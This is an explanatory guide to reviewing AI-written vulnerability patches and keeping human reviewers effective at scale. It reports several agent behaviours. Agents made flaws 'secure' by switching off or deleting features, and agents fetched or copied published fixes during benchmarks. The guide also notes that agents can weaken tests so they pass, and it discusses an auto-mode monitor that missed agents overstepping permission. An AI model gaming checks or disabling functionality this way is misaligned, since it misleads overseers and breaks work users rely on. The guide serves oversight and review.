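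In its reports, Anthropic labels AI-discovered flaws and includes a candidate patch where it can, noting where the patch came from. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as people's, and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a real exploit, because an engineer can check them straight away. That is a good reason to include the proof of concept in a private report even when the company plans to keep it from the public.

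Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends unreviewed findings to projects that opt in, and maintainers can pause the reports. The reports have no mandatory deadline unless Anthropic later validates them, which is sensible because maintainers shouldn't face publication of a claim nobody has checked. Testers examined 97 critical and high-severity findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid.

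Even perfect reports can arrive faster than maintainers can act on them. If a project can fix four flaws a week and receives 60 valid reports on the same day, each with a 30-day deadline, it will fix about 17 in time, and the other 43 will become public without a patch. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with the maintainers before it sends a large batch, except for flaws under active exploitation. If the reports arrived at four a week, the project could fix each flaw within days of hearing about it.

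However, the last of the 60 reports would not go out for about 15 weeks, and its deadline would start only then. Pacing protects the maintainers from an impossible deadline, but the users of their software remain exposed while the finder holds reports back. The finder should therefore report the most dangerous flaws first and tell the maintainers how many reports are waiting, so they can ask for help or take them sooner.

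## Reviewing an AI-written patch

Once the reviewer has confirmed the invoice flaw, the company can examine the agent's patch. A good patch closes the flaw without disrupting any legitimate use of the service. AI agents have become very good at making the original exploit fail, but a patch that does so may still leave the flaw open to other exploits or disrupt legitimate use.

A patch that stops the original exploit may still fail against variants or break the program's normal behaviour. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ software. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original exploit for 97.2% of the flaws, but it also stopped variants and preserved normal behaviour for only 59.2%. The researchers chose flaws whose proper fix lay away from the point where the program crashed, so the gap is probably smaller for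 easier flaws.

The invoice company's engineer works through these steps and then accepts, amends or rejects the patch:

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the cause | A patch to the place where the damage appears instead of the place where the mistake is | The same mistake in another part of the code |
| Rerun the original exploit | A patch that doesn't work at all | Every other way to reach the flaw |
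| Try variants | A patch that blocks one input or one route | Variants that nobody thought of |
| Run the existing tests | Damage to behaviour that someone has already written a test for | Damage to anything else |
| Add a test of intended behaviour | A patch that locks out legitimate users | Legitimate uses that the test's author doesn't know about |
| Read the change for scope | Disabled features, unrelated edits, weakened tests | A small error in a line that belongs there |

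An automated pipeline can do the reruns and run the existing tests before the engineer opens the pull request. The engineer should still determine the cause before reading the patch, because a tidy patch can make a wrong explanation look right.

### Confirming the cause

A program may crash far from the mistake that caused the crash. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates each Ruby program, and its interpreter runs the translation. The compiler sometimes packed a function's inputs in the wrong form, and the interpreter crashed when it tried to read them. mruby's developers corrected the compiler. An agent instead added a check to the interpreter at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation could still cause one, and some programs could run with the wrong inputs and give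 no error.

Agents often patch a function named in the crash report. On an older benchmark of public flaws, 81% of Codex's patches did so. The share was still 64% for flaws where the developers had made the real fix elsewhere.

*EviRepair* (2026) describes a system in which agents settle five facts before any of them writes a patch. The invoice company could use the same five as a one-page brief:

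| Fact | Entry for the invoice flaw |
|---|---|
| Root cause | For one type of request, the library never checks that the invoice belongs to the visitor's account. |
| Attack path | A logged-in customer's request reaches the code that fetches the invoice without passing an ownership check. |
| Test oracle | Before the patch, account A receives the random number in account B's invoice. Afterwards, the service refuses and logs the refusal. |
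| What to block | Any request for an invoice from an account that has no permission to see it |
| What to preserve | Customers can download their own invoices, and accountants can download their clients'. |

The agent can draft most of the brief from the code and the sandbox log. Someone who knows the customers needs to fill in the last entry, and should do so before the agent writes any code.

### Rerunning the exploit and trying variants

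The original exploit should fail against the patched program, but one failed run is weak evidence that the patch works, because some flaws depend on timing and don't trigger every time. For this reason, Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran each exploit ten times against the patched program. Ten runs are enough for an exploit that used to work half the time, since it would fail all ten only about once in a thousand if the patch did nothing. An exploit that used to work one time in ten would still fail all ten 35% of the time, and it would take 44 failed runs to bring that below 1%.

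The exploit might also fail for a reason unrelated to the patch, such as an expired test account. The security firm Trail of Bits (2026) checks for this by running the exploit a third time. The exploit should work on the original code, fail on the patched code, and work again once the engineer removes the patch. If it still fails on the third run, something other than the patch was stopping it.

Variants are different inputs or routes that reach the same flaw. When Shen and colleagues tested Codex's patches against variants, the share of flaws for which the patches held fell from 97.2% to 81.7%. They used two kinds of fuzzing to find variants. Gradually changing the original exploit for ten minutes produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 from ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original exploit but failed a later test, 41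 had only added a local check near the crash.

The company can check for the invoice flaw by testing every combination of request and account. Fuzzing for crashes won't help, because the flaw doesn't crash the service. Suppose eight types of request return an invoice, and four kinds of account might make those requests: the customer, the customer's accountant, a former accountant and an unrelated customer. That makes 32 combinations, which a script can try in a few seconds. The service should refuse the 16 that involve a former accountant or an unrelated customer.

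A fresh agent can look for variants that aren't on the list. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports on 117 rounds in which a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent tried again. The attacker won 115. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. The results suggest that an agent that has read the patch is a much harder test than the old exploit. They don't show that 98% of patches are bad, because the rounds belonged to continuing sessions. The invoice company's existing run request covers this check, as long as it stays within the limits.

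### Testing what should still work

Most projects have automated tests, and a patch that breaks one needs an explanation. Passing them all is weaker evidence that a patch is correct than it seems. Le and colleagues had three Claude models patch 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. They then tested the patches with each project's existing tests and with the tests its developers had added when they fixed the bug.

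| Model | Original exploit stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The models scored about the same on the existing tests. The weakest model did slightly better on them than the strongest, although fewer than half of the weakest model's patches passed the developers' new tests. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit failed the new tests.

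A bug in PHP shows how this happens. PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint had an unexpected type. PHP's developers corrected the check that sorted the types. A more cautious patch could instead raise an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But PHP is designed to allow one endpoint to be a number and the other a number written as text, and the cautious patch would break every program that relies on this.

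The developers' tests may reject some acceptable patches, because a test that expects one exact result will fail a patch that solves the problem in another reasonable way. The 60.7% is therefore best read as the share of patches that behaved as the developers intended. The share of usable patches may be somewhat higher.

A newly discovered flaw has no such test yet, so someone has to write one. Even a flaw that has been fixed may not have one. While assembling 20 published flaws for *cve bench*, the developer giovannigatti found that many fixes came without tests. He had Claude Sonnet write the missing tests from the advisory, the old code and the fix, and checked that each one failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

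An agent can also write the invoice company's test, but a person should state the expected results in ordinary words for the agent to turn into code. If the agent works from the mistaken rule that only an invoice's owner may download it, it will write a patch that is too strict and a test that the patch passes. Here, the person should mark the other 16 combinations, those with the customer and the current accountant, as requests that must succeed. The invoice patch then fails the test when the script logs in as the current accountant.

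The company can also check whether a patch changes how the program handles ordinary requests. Shen and colleagues ran harmless inputs through each patched program and compared the results with those from a correctly fixed version. Without this comparison, the agents' average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that every one was faulty. A company has no correctly fixed version, but it can compare the patched program with the old one by running several hundred made-up requests through both. An engineer then looks at every difference, which should occur only on requests that the patch was meant to refuse.

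### Reading the change for scope

The engineer now reads the pull request line by line and checks how each change relates to the flaw. Willison (2026) relays an account from a game developer who had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review. The model went through the whole product and "made the insecure things secure by turning them off", marking each feature to be turned on again later. This is one team's experience, though with a recent model. Shen and colleagues saw a similar case in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, where an agent prevented a memory error by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

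An exploit test can't detect that a patch has disabled a feature, because an attack on a disabled feature fails. The invoice agent could pass every exploit test by blocking the vulnerable type of request for all users.

Large patches deserve closer review. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) examined AI-written patches for ordinary software issues and found that new vulnerabilities were more common in patches that touched more files and added more lines. They were also more common when the issue report didn't describe the expected behaviour or how to reproduce the problem. The models were from 2024, and harder problems may need bigger patches, so size alone is not a reason to reject a patch.

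For the invoice flaw, the engineer might expect a dozen new lines in one file and a new test. If the pull request also updates another library or changes the login settings, the agent should move those edits to their own request, so that someone can judge them separately. Edits to existing tests need a specific reason, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

Reading a patch is a poor way to catch small errors in plausible code, such as a limit that is one too high, and it becomes less reliable as a long queue of patches tires the reviewer. The invoice company's policy requires two approvers for this merge because the patch changes permissions. The second approver will add more by checking the list of 32 combinations than by rereading the same dozen lines.

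### Accepting, amending or rejecting

The engineer accepts a patch that passes every step. Amending makes sense when the patch fixes the right cause and the remaining problem is small. The invoice patch fits this case because it needs only a rule that lets current accountants through. After any amendment, the pipeline reruns the exploit, the variants and the tests. The approval covers only the exact version tested, and the merge permissions should stop anyone from changing it afterwards.

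If the patch addresses the wrong cause, rejecting it is usually quicker than repairing it. The engineer then corrects the brief and has the agent start again. Giving an agent more time without better information seems to achieve little. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, Codex's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

An engineer can also ask several agents for a patch and compare the results. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which another agent chose between patches that had all passed the automated checks. On the flaws where some of those patches were wrong, its choices were nearly always better than the best single agent's patches, and otherwise equally good. Three candidates were enough on average. Comparing patches could also help an engineer, because a patch that treats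 only the symptom is easier to recognise beside one that fixes the cause. The method won't help if every agent overlooks the same problem.

Rejecting the patch leaves the flaw open while the agent tries again. If the risk is high, the company can turn off the faulty type of request in the meantime. Astra did the same, but here a person has made the choice, knows which customers it affects and has set a date for undoing it.

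### The Spring AI flaw

Spring AI is a toolkit for building AI models into Java applications. A flaw disclosed in 2026 could let an attacker run code on a server that used it. Broadly, the software inserted users' text into an expression, a kind of short formula, and passed it to an evaluator. The evaluator could do far more than the task required, so a malicious expression could do serious damage.

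One obvious way to fix this is to filter the user's text so that certain characters lose their special meaning before the evaluator sees them. Another is to replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can do only what the task needs. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the password-manager company 1Password, reports that both models tested often chose the filter. The company considers the restricted evaluator the correct fix.

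A patch that filters input and a patch that restricts the evaluator both stop the original exploit, and both may well pass the existing tests, but they differ against variants of the exploit. The filter protects only against the characters its author thought of, and only on the routes that pass through it. Any text that gets past it reaches an evaluator as dangerous as before. The restricted evaluator can receive a malicious expression intact and still do little harm, because it can't carry the expression out.

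Both patches need a test of intended behaviour. The filter might garble a surname with an apostrophe, and the restricted evaluator might reject a complicated but legitimate expression that some application depends on.

Reading for scope could mislead the reviewer here, because the filter adds only a few lines in one place, while replacing the evaluator is likely to be a larger change with more to check. A reviewer who prefers small patches would pick the filter, which is the weaker fix. The brief helps to prevent this if it gives the root cause as "the evaluator can do too much", since a patch that leaves the evaluator alone clearly hasn't dealt with that cause. The filter can still be used for a few days if the replacement takes longer to test.

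More than a third of the patches that 1Password classed as fixing a flaw were fragile because they blocked access to something dangerous instead of removing it.

### 1Password's study and its critics

Spring AI was one of six recently disclosed flaws in the study. 1Password chose recent ones because the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, and each needed changes in several files, functions or paths through the code. The researchers used two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They combined nine prompts with three setups and ran each combination 20 times, which made 540 attempts per model for each flaw and 6,480 in all. They left out 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked up the real fix. The other 6,080 came out as follows:

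| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

1Password had expected more than 67% to be clean fixes. An attempt cost $2.11 with the OpenAI model and $2.81 with Anthropic's, including automated validation. Confirming that a patch is complete is the expensive part, and these figures don't include it.

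Some of the prompts contained deliberately wrong information about the cause or the fix. With correct guidance, 31% of the patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% with wrong guidance. These figures come from the study's 26 October update. The August version gave 65.0% and 15.2%, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the paper at length. 1Password's page doesn't explain the change. The overall result of 26.0% and the figure for wrong guidance stayed the same, so the company probably didn't regrade all the patches. It may have changed which prompts count as correct guidance. In both versions, wrong guidance at least halves the success rate, which is a good reason to have a person check the brief before the agent starts.

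After the study was published, critics objected that its constraints had held the models back. 1Password had used default tool settings, cost limits and possibly wrong information to imitate developers' working conditions. It accepts that these may have limited the agents, and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. Anthropic advised the researchers to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

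The objection is reasonable, and Le and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much it might explain. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each C or C++ project, the share of exploits it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share of its patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two patches out of 25. For Go projects, showing the model a readable proof of concept raised the share of exploits stopped from 69.4% to 95.2% and the share of patches passing the new tests from 41.9% to 48.4%. The extra information helped the model stop exploits much more than it helped it write patches that passed the developers' tests. A newer model might make better use of that information.

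The grading is a more serious weakness. Flyingpenguin points out that the two models graded the patches themselves, and that their grades matched the researchers' only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw Copy Fail, the official fix used as the answer key contained an error that the maintainers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced that error in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24 of those. The true share of clean fixes for that flaw must therefore be lower than reported, while the constraints may have pushed results down across the study. With errors in both directions, the 26.0% figure isn't precise enough to use for planning, and the study is more useful for its account of how patches go wrong.

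It also lacks a comparison with people, who make the same kinds of mistake. The Linux maintainers' own first fix for Copy Fail was faulty. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of flaws that needed more than one patch, describes an older case in which developers added a check on device names that created a new vulnerability, which a later patch had to fix. A company that reviews AI-written patches this carefully should probably review its engineers' patches just as carefully.

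### Evidence that patches are improving

Team Atlanta, which competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, got more encouraging results than 1Password. In February 2026, it tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the contest's final, and its researchers read all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the crashes (71%). In 2025, an earlier model had correctly fixed 33 (52%) of the same set.

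Even for the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong. The researchers found 145 such patches and sorted them into overlapping types. In 55 cases the patch changed normal behaviour, in 38 it treated the symptom, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak. The test of intended behaviour, the confirmation of the cause and the variants are meant to catch these three problems, but a company that relies only on the original exploit and its existing tests will miss many of them.

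The 71% and PatchBench's 59.2% come from different sets of flaws, so the difference between them doesn't show that patches got worse between February and September. None of these studies tested the strongest models available by November, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. Le and colleagues' results rose from 43.8% to 60.7% over three models, which suggests that newer models would do better still.

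Published scores can also overstate an agent's ability. Le and colleagues saw one agent search the web and fetch the official fix within its first four actions, and another find a closely related fix in the project's history and copy it almost line for line. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches on a public benchmark closely resembled the developers' own, possibly because the models had seen those fixes in training. When a company has just discovered a flaw, there is no published fix for an agent to copy. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests asking vendors of patching tools whether their scores included the maintainers' tests, and whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history.

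### Human review at Google

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that has been fuzzing open-source projects since 2016. In July 2026, Google connected it to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that writes patches. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of each crash, and CodeMender looks for the root cause and writes a fix. The system then checks in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and passes its functional tests. Finally, Google engineers review the patch before the maintainers see it.

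The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ projects, where the test oracle is clear. Maintainers can opt out, and Google sends nothing to projects whose rules forbid AI-written code.

Google calls the engineers' review a temporary measure for the test period. The automated checks that Kilian and Ingram list are close to those that Le and colleagues found too weak to identify a good patch, so removing the engineers would leave much more of the checking to the maintainers. Google could decide when removing them is safe by counting how often they amend or reject a patch that has passed all the automated checks. The announcement doesn't include this figure or the number of patches maintainers have accepted.

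Google's Chrome team uses a similar sequence. One agent proposes several patches, a critic agent picks one, and other agents write tests for it before a developer reviews the result. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, but didn't publish how many of the fixes caused regressions. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how well the review works.

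### Patch the Planet's results

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, involves people much earlier. Engineers from Trail of Bits first ask the maintainers what kind of help they want. Before reporting any finding, the engineers review it by hand, which includes reproducing it, removing duplicates and correcting its severity. OpenAI says this step is essential because its models still produce many false positives. The engineers then write patches with the help of AI, following each project's preferences.

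Patch the Planet opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects in its first week, and maintainers had merged 37 of them by the time Trail of Bits published *Introducing Patch the Planet*. Some maintainers preferred to write their own fixes. The developers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, received eight private reports and fixed all the reported problems within hours.

The programme's running total has since reached 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. The engineers have written patches for 679 of these issues, and the other 1,376 are waiting for one. Maintainers have merged the patches for 472 issues, and those for 207 are still open. The total has no category for rejected patches, so we can't tell from it how often maintainers reject them. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the patches had needed only minor changes, though the firm chose which comments to publish.

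In October, Trail of Bits reported that it had reviewed more than 130 merged pull requests by its own engineers and confirmed 21 regressions. Sixteen broke something that used to work, four affected builds or tests, and one made the software slower. None weakened a security protection. At most about 16% of the pull requests caused a regression, a much better record than 1Password's figures would suggest. The comparison is loose because Trail of Bits counted only patches that its engineers had thought worth submitting and maintainers had accepted. The firm also works with OpenAI on the programme and was checking its own work. Still, both a skilled engineer and a maintainer had missed each of the 21 regressions in review.

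An agent looked for the regressions by examining each patch and trying to demonstrate any problem on a running copy of the software, before and after the change. In a single run it raised 58 possible regressions. Engineers confirmed 21 and spent time on the other 37. Trail of Bits has since released a tool with stricter rules about evidence, which produced 25% fewer false alarms than an ordinary request to review the change but left some of the known regressions unconfirmed. The invoice company could use such a tool to point its engineer towards likely problems, but shouldn't treat a clean result as approval.

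Trail of Bits has also used AI for a safer kind of patching. Linux developers often fix a flaw in the newest version but never apply the fix to older versions that many organisations still run. The firm's engineers used Codex to find these missing fixes, starting with those that fitted the older code unchanged and then moving to those that needed adapting. By autumn, the older versions had gained 149 fixes this way. These patches are easier to review than new ones because the maintainers have already accepted the original fix, so the reviewer only has to check that it suits the older code.

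## Keeping reviewers effective when the volume is high

An approval gate protects customers only if the reviewer would notice a bad patch. The engineer who reviews the invoice patch has clear instructions, a list of 32 combinations to test and an hour for the review. An engineer with 60 more patches waiting has the same authority to reject one, but may not look closely enough to find a reason to do so.

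Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion too readily. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. Approval fatigue occurs when people answer many similar requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both can affect people who say they distrust the machine. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

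### How often reviewers notice a fault

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

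The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about the damage. They were also approving single commands in the middle of other work, and people give that less attention than a patch review. The 13.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of bad patches an engineer would catch. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to patch review, since a long queue of patches is repetitive too.

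Experiments suggest that code reviewers find more vulnerabilities when they are told to look for them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which several developers missed a common, easily detected vulnerability, while many in another group found it after the researchers told them the change contained one. Braz and Aeberhard (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a weaker hint on 150 people, most of them experienced developers. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further improvement, even when it matched the flaws in the code.

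The invoice company can apply the first result with almost no extra work by asking every reviewer what the patch might leave open or break. Given the second result, the company's own review steps probably help only if each one makes the engineer run or compare something, because having a list to read made little difference to the participants.

Large changes are harder to review. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarises a comparison of 516 reviews that caught a security flaw in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Reviews that covered more directories were more likely to miss the flaw, while longer reviews were more likely to catch it.

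### What acceptance rates and review times show

Approval rates and speeds are easier to find than measured error rates, but they are weaker evidence of how well people review. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, which might mean that they are careless or that nearly all the requests are harmless. A better clue is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. They seem quite willing to say no when they have an opinion about what the agent is asking.

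The largest body of evidence on pull requests comes from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' contributions to GitHub projects, mostly from 2025. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in the dataset. Of those that had closed, maintainers had merged 61.5%, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other requests. Security requests took a median of 3.9 hours to close, while the others took about 7 minutes. Security requests also drew more than twice as many review comments.

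Most of the difference in acceptance came from size, since security requests tended to be much larger, so the difference is weak evidence of careful review. Among requests with short or medium-length descriptions, maintainers merged about 86% of the security ones and 84% of the rest, usually within minutes. They accepted security requests less often only when the descriptions were long, at 53.4% against 60.2% for other requests.

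The extra time doesn't seem to have caught many flaws. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) scanned 675 security requests from the same dataset for new weaknesses. Their breakdown by agent implies that the scanner flagged about 51 of the 354 merged requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%), so maintainers were about as likely to accept a flagged request as an unflagged one. Some alerts may be false, and maintainers reject requests for other good reasons, but neither a long wait nor a low acceptance rate shows that reviewers are finding security flaws.

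Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' requests. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so the reviewers may simply have had more work. The study did not measure code quality, and if the agents improved during 2025, some of the rise in approvals was justified.

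Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests from people. Both trends could be real if reviewers are checking more pull requests but putting less effort into each one.

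A company that counts every human comment as a review will overestimate how much scrutiny its patches get. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that only 16% of 33,596 agent requests had any comments from a human reviewer. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error.

### Working through 2,000 pull requests

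In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, an interviewer asked GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira what a company should change if an agent could open 2,000 pull requests overnight. At an assumed 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take one person 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. Few people can review code carefully for that many hours a week, and at three hours each workday the review would take nearly 67 weeks. AI-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

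Oliveira recommends removing duplicates, grouping fixes into campaigns and ranking them by evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can reach the flaw, and how important the system is. He works for a company that sells the agent, but the arithmetic supports his advice. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 requests are duplicates that a program can remove, and another 1,200 apply one of 40 standard fixes, each in 30 places. An engineer might spend an hour reviewing each standard fix and two minutes checking each place it is applied, or two hours per group and 80 hours for all 40. The remaining 400 requests still need 30 minutes each, or 200 hours, so the total falls from 1,000 hours to 280.

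With grouping, a mistake in a standard fix reaches 30 places. Grouping suits changes that really are identical, such as replacing one unsafe function with a safe one. The invoice patch should not be grouped, because its correctness depends on who is allowed to see an invoice.

Ranking changes which flaws stay open longest, though it saves no time. Suppose the 100 most serious flaws are all among the 400 individual requests. If the engineer works through the 280 hours of requests in random order, the last of the patches for those flaws will probably wait until the seventh week. If the engineer starts with those 100, they take 50 hours and are finished on Tuesday of the second week.

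A cap on open requests stops the agent from writing patches long before anyone can read them. The company could limit the queue to 20 hours of reviewing, which is 40 individual requests or 10 groups. No patch would then wait more than half a working week for a full-time reviewer. Without a cap, a patch from the first night might wait for weeks while other people changed the code around it, and someone would have to test it again. The cap doesn't change how long the underlying flaws stay unfixed, so urgent patches should be exempt from it.

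| Arrangement | Reviewing time | When the 100 most serious patches are done |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate requests in random order | 1,000 hours | About week 25 |
| Duplicates removed and similar fixes grouped | 280 hours | About week 7 |
| The same, with the most serious first | 280 hours | Week 2 |
| The same, with a cap of 20 hours' work | 280 hours | Week 2, with each patch recently written and tested |

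None of this helps if requests keep arriving faster than people can review them. One full-time reviewer can handle 80 individual requests a week, so if the agent produces 100, the backlog grows by 20 every week. The company then has to hire reviewers, scan less code or stop requiring approval for some changes.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-placed approvals | Indirect: users reject plans much more often than single commands | Dropping an approval that mattered |
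| An instruction to look for security flaws | An experiment found a large effect | Almost none |
| Evidence attached to each request | Widely recommended, but with no direct test of whether reviewers then catch more faults | Convincing evidence for a bad patch |
| A reviewer independent of the requester | Only comparisons between existing projects | A second person's time |
| Planted faults | Tested as a way to measure detection, not to improve it | Reviewing time, and the chance of a planted fault reaching customers |
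| Rotation | Untested | Losing people who know the code |
| A second model as a first filter | Tested on agents' commands and on samples of vulnerable code | Reviewers who trust its verdict too much |

Asking for fewer approvals is a sensible first step, because people who face too many find ways around them. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking before it runs shell commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automated checks for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the agent's work affects other teams, such as when reviewing a colleague's pull request. The invoice company could similarly drop the approval for each file the agent edits and keep the one for the merge.

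Attached evidence should let the reviewer check a claim quickly. SRLabs recommends a looser version of Czarniak's routing rule that accepts either a working test or an argument that an attacker can reach the flaw. A test written by the agent isn't enough alone, and maintainers seem to know this. In Rabbi and colleagues' analysis, security requests that included test code had about half the odds of being merged as those that didn't, after allowing for other factors.

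Review can easily lose its independence when the person who asks an agent for a patch also approves it. Agarwal and colleagues found that only the developer who invoked the agent had examined 40.1% of agents' requests. Agents' requests come out better or worse than people's depending on whether those count as independently reviewed. Adding more reviewers may do little. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects that linked thorough review to fewer vulnerabilities but found little effect from the number of reviewers. For changes to permissions or payments, SRLabs asks for a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. The second approver of the invoice patch could write one sentence on who will lose access, and someone who can't do that isn't ready to approve it.

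Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of the agents' requests, and adding a second check on anyone who approves a long run of them. Rotation would probably work best for routine patches, but the company needs the person who remembers the accountants to review the invoice patch.

A second model can check every patch without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions went on. Auto mode is weaker at judging whether the user has given permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something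 the user had agreed to. The invoice company can avoid that mistake by using an ordinary program to look up the approval in the company's records.

Tests on code are less complete. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that reviewed their own vulnerable code recognised 70 of 89 flaws (78.7%). Every sample was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Until the company has measured both missed flaws and false alarms on its own patches, it should use the filter to decide which patches get the closest reading, not which ones skip review. Reviewers should also record their own opinion before they see the model's, or automation bias will keep their review from being an independent check.

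### Measuring detection with planted faults

The company can measure its own version of the 13.6% figure by planting faults. Someone takes a correct patch, adds a realistic mistake and puts it in the normal queue. In a copy of the invoice patch, the mistake might be a missing check that lets former accountants keep their access. A separate program must block the merge whatever the reviewer decides. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. Managers shouldn't punish individuals for the results, or reviewers will start rejecting good patches to protect themselves.

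If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, their measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. At 30 minutes each, the 20 tests take 10 hours, so a small team might spread them over several months and combine the results.

The value of approvals depends on the share of bad patches that reviewers catch. If 20% of patches that pass the automated checks are wrong, as in Team Atlanta's test, 2,000 such patches include 400 bad ones. Reviewers who catch 70% of the bad patches let 120 through, while those who catch 30% let 280 through, although the number of signatures is the same.

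### Signs that review is failing

Planted faults are too expensive to use every day, but the company can watch for cheaper signs between tests:

| Sign | How to measure it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time is unrelated to the size of the change | For each reviewer, compare lines changed with the time between opening the change and deciding. Leave out time in the queue. | Large changes may be repetitive, or the reviewer may have read them elsewhere. |
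| Reviewers accept nearly everything | Calculate the monthly share of requests approved without amendment, by reviewer and type of change. | The patches may be good. |
| Faults appear only after release | Divide the faults caught in review by all faults found in review or later. | A few faults may have been impossible to see in the code. |
| Comments become rare | Count human comments per thousand changed lines, leaving out instructions to agents. | The automated checks may now catch what people used to mention. |

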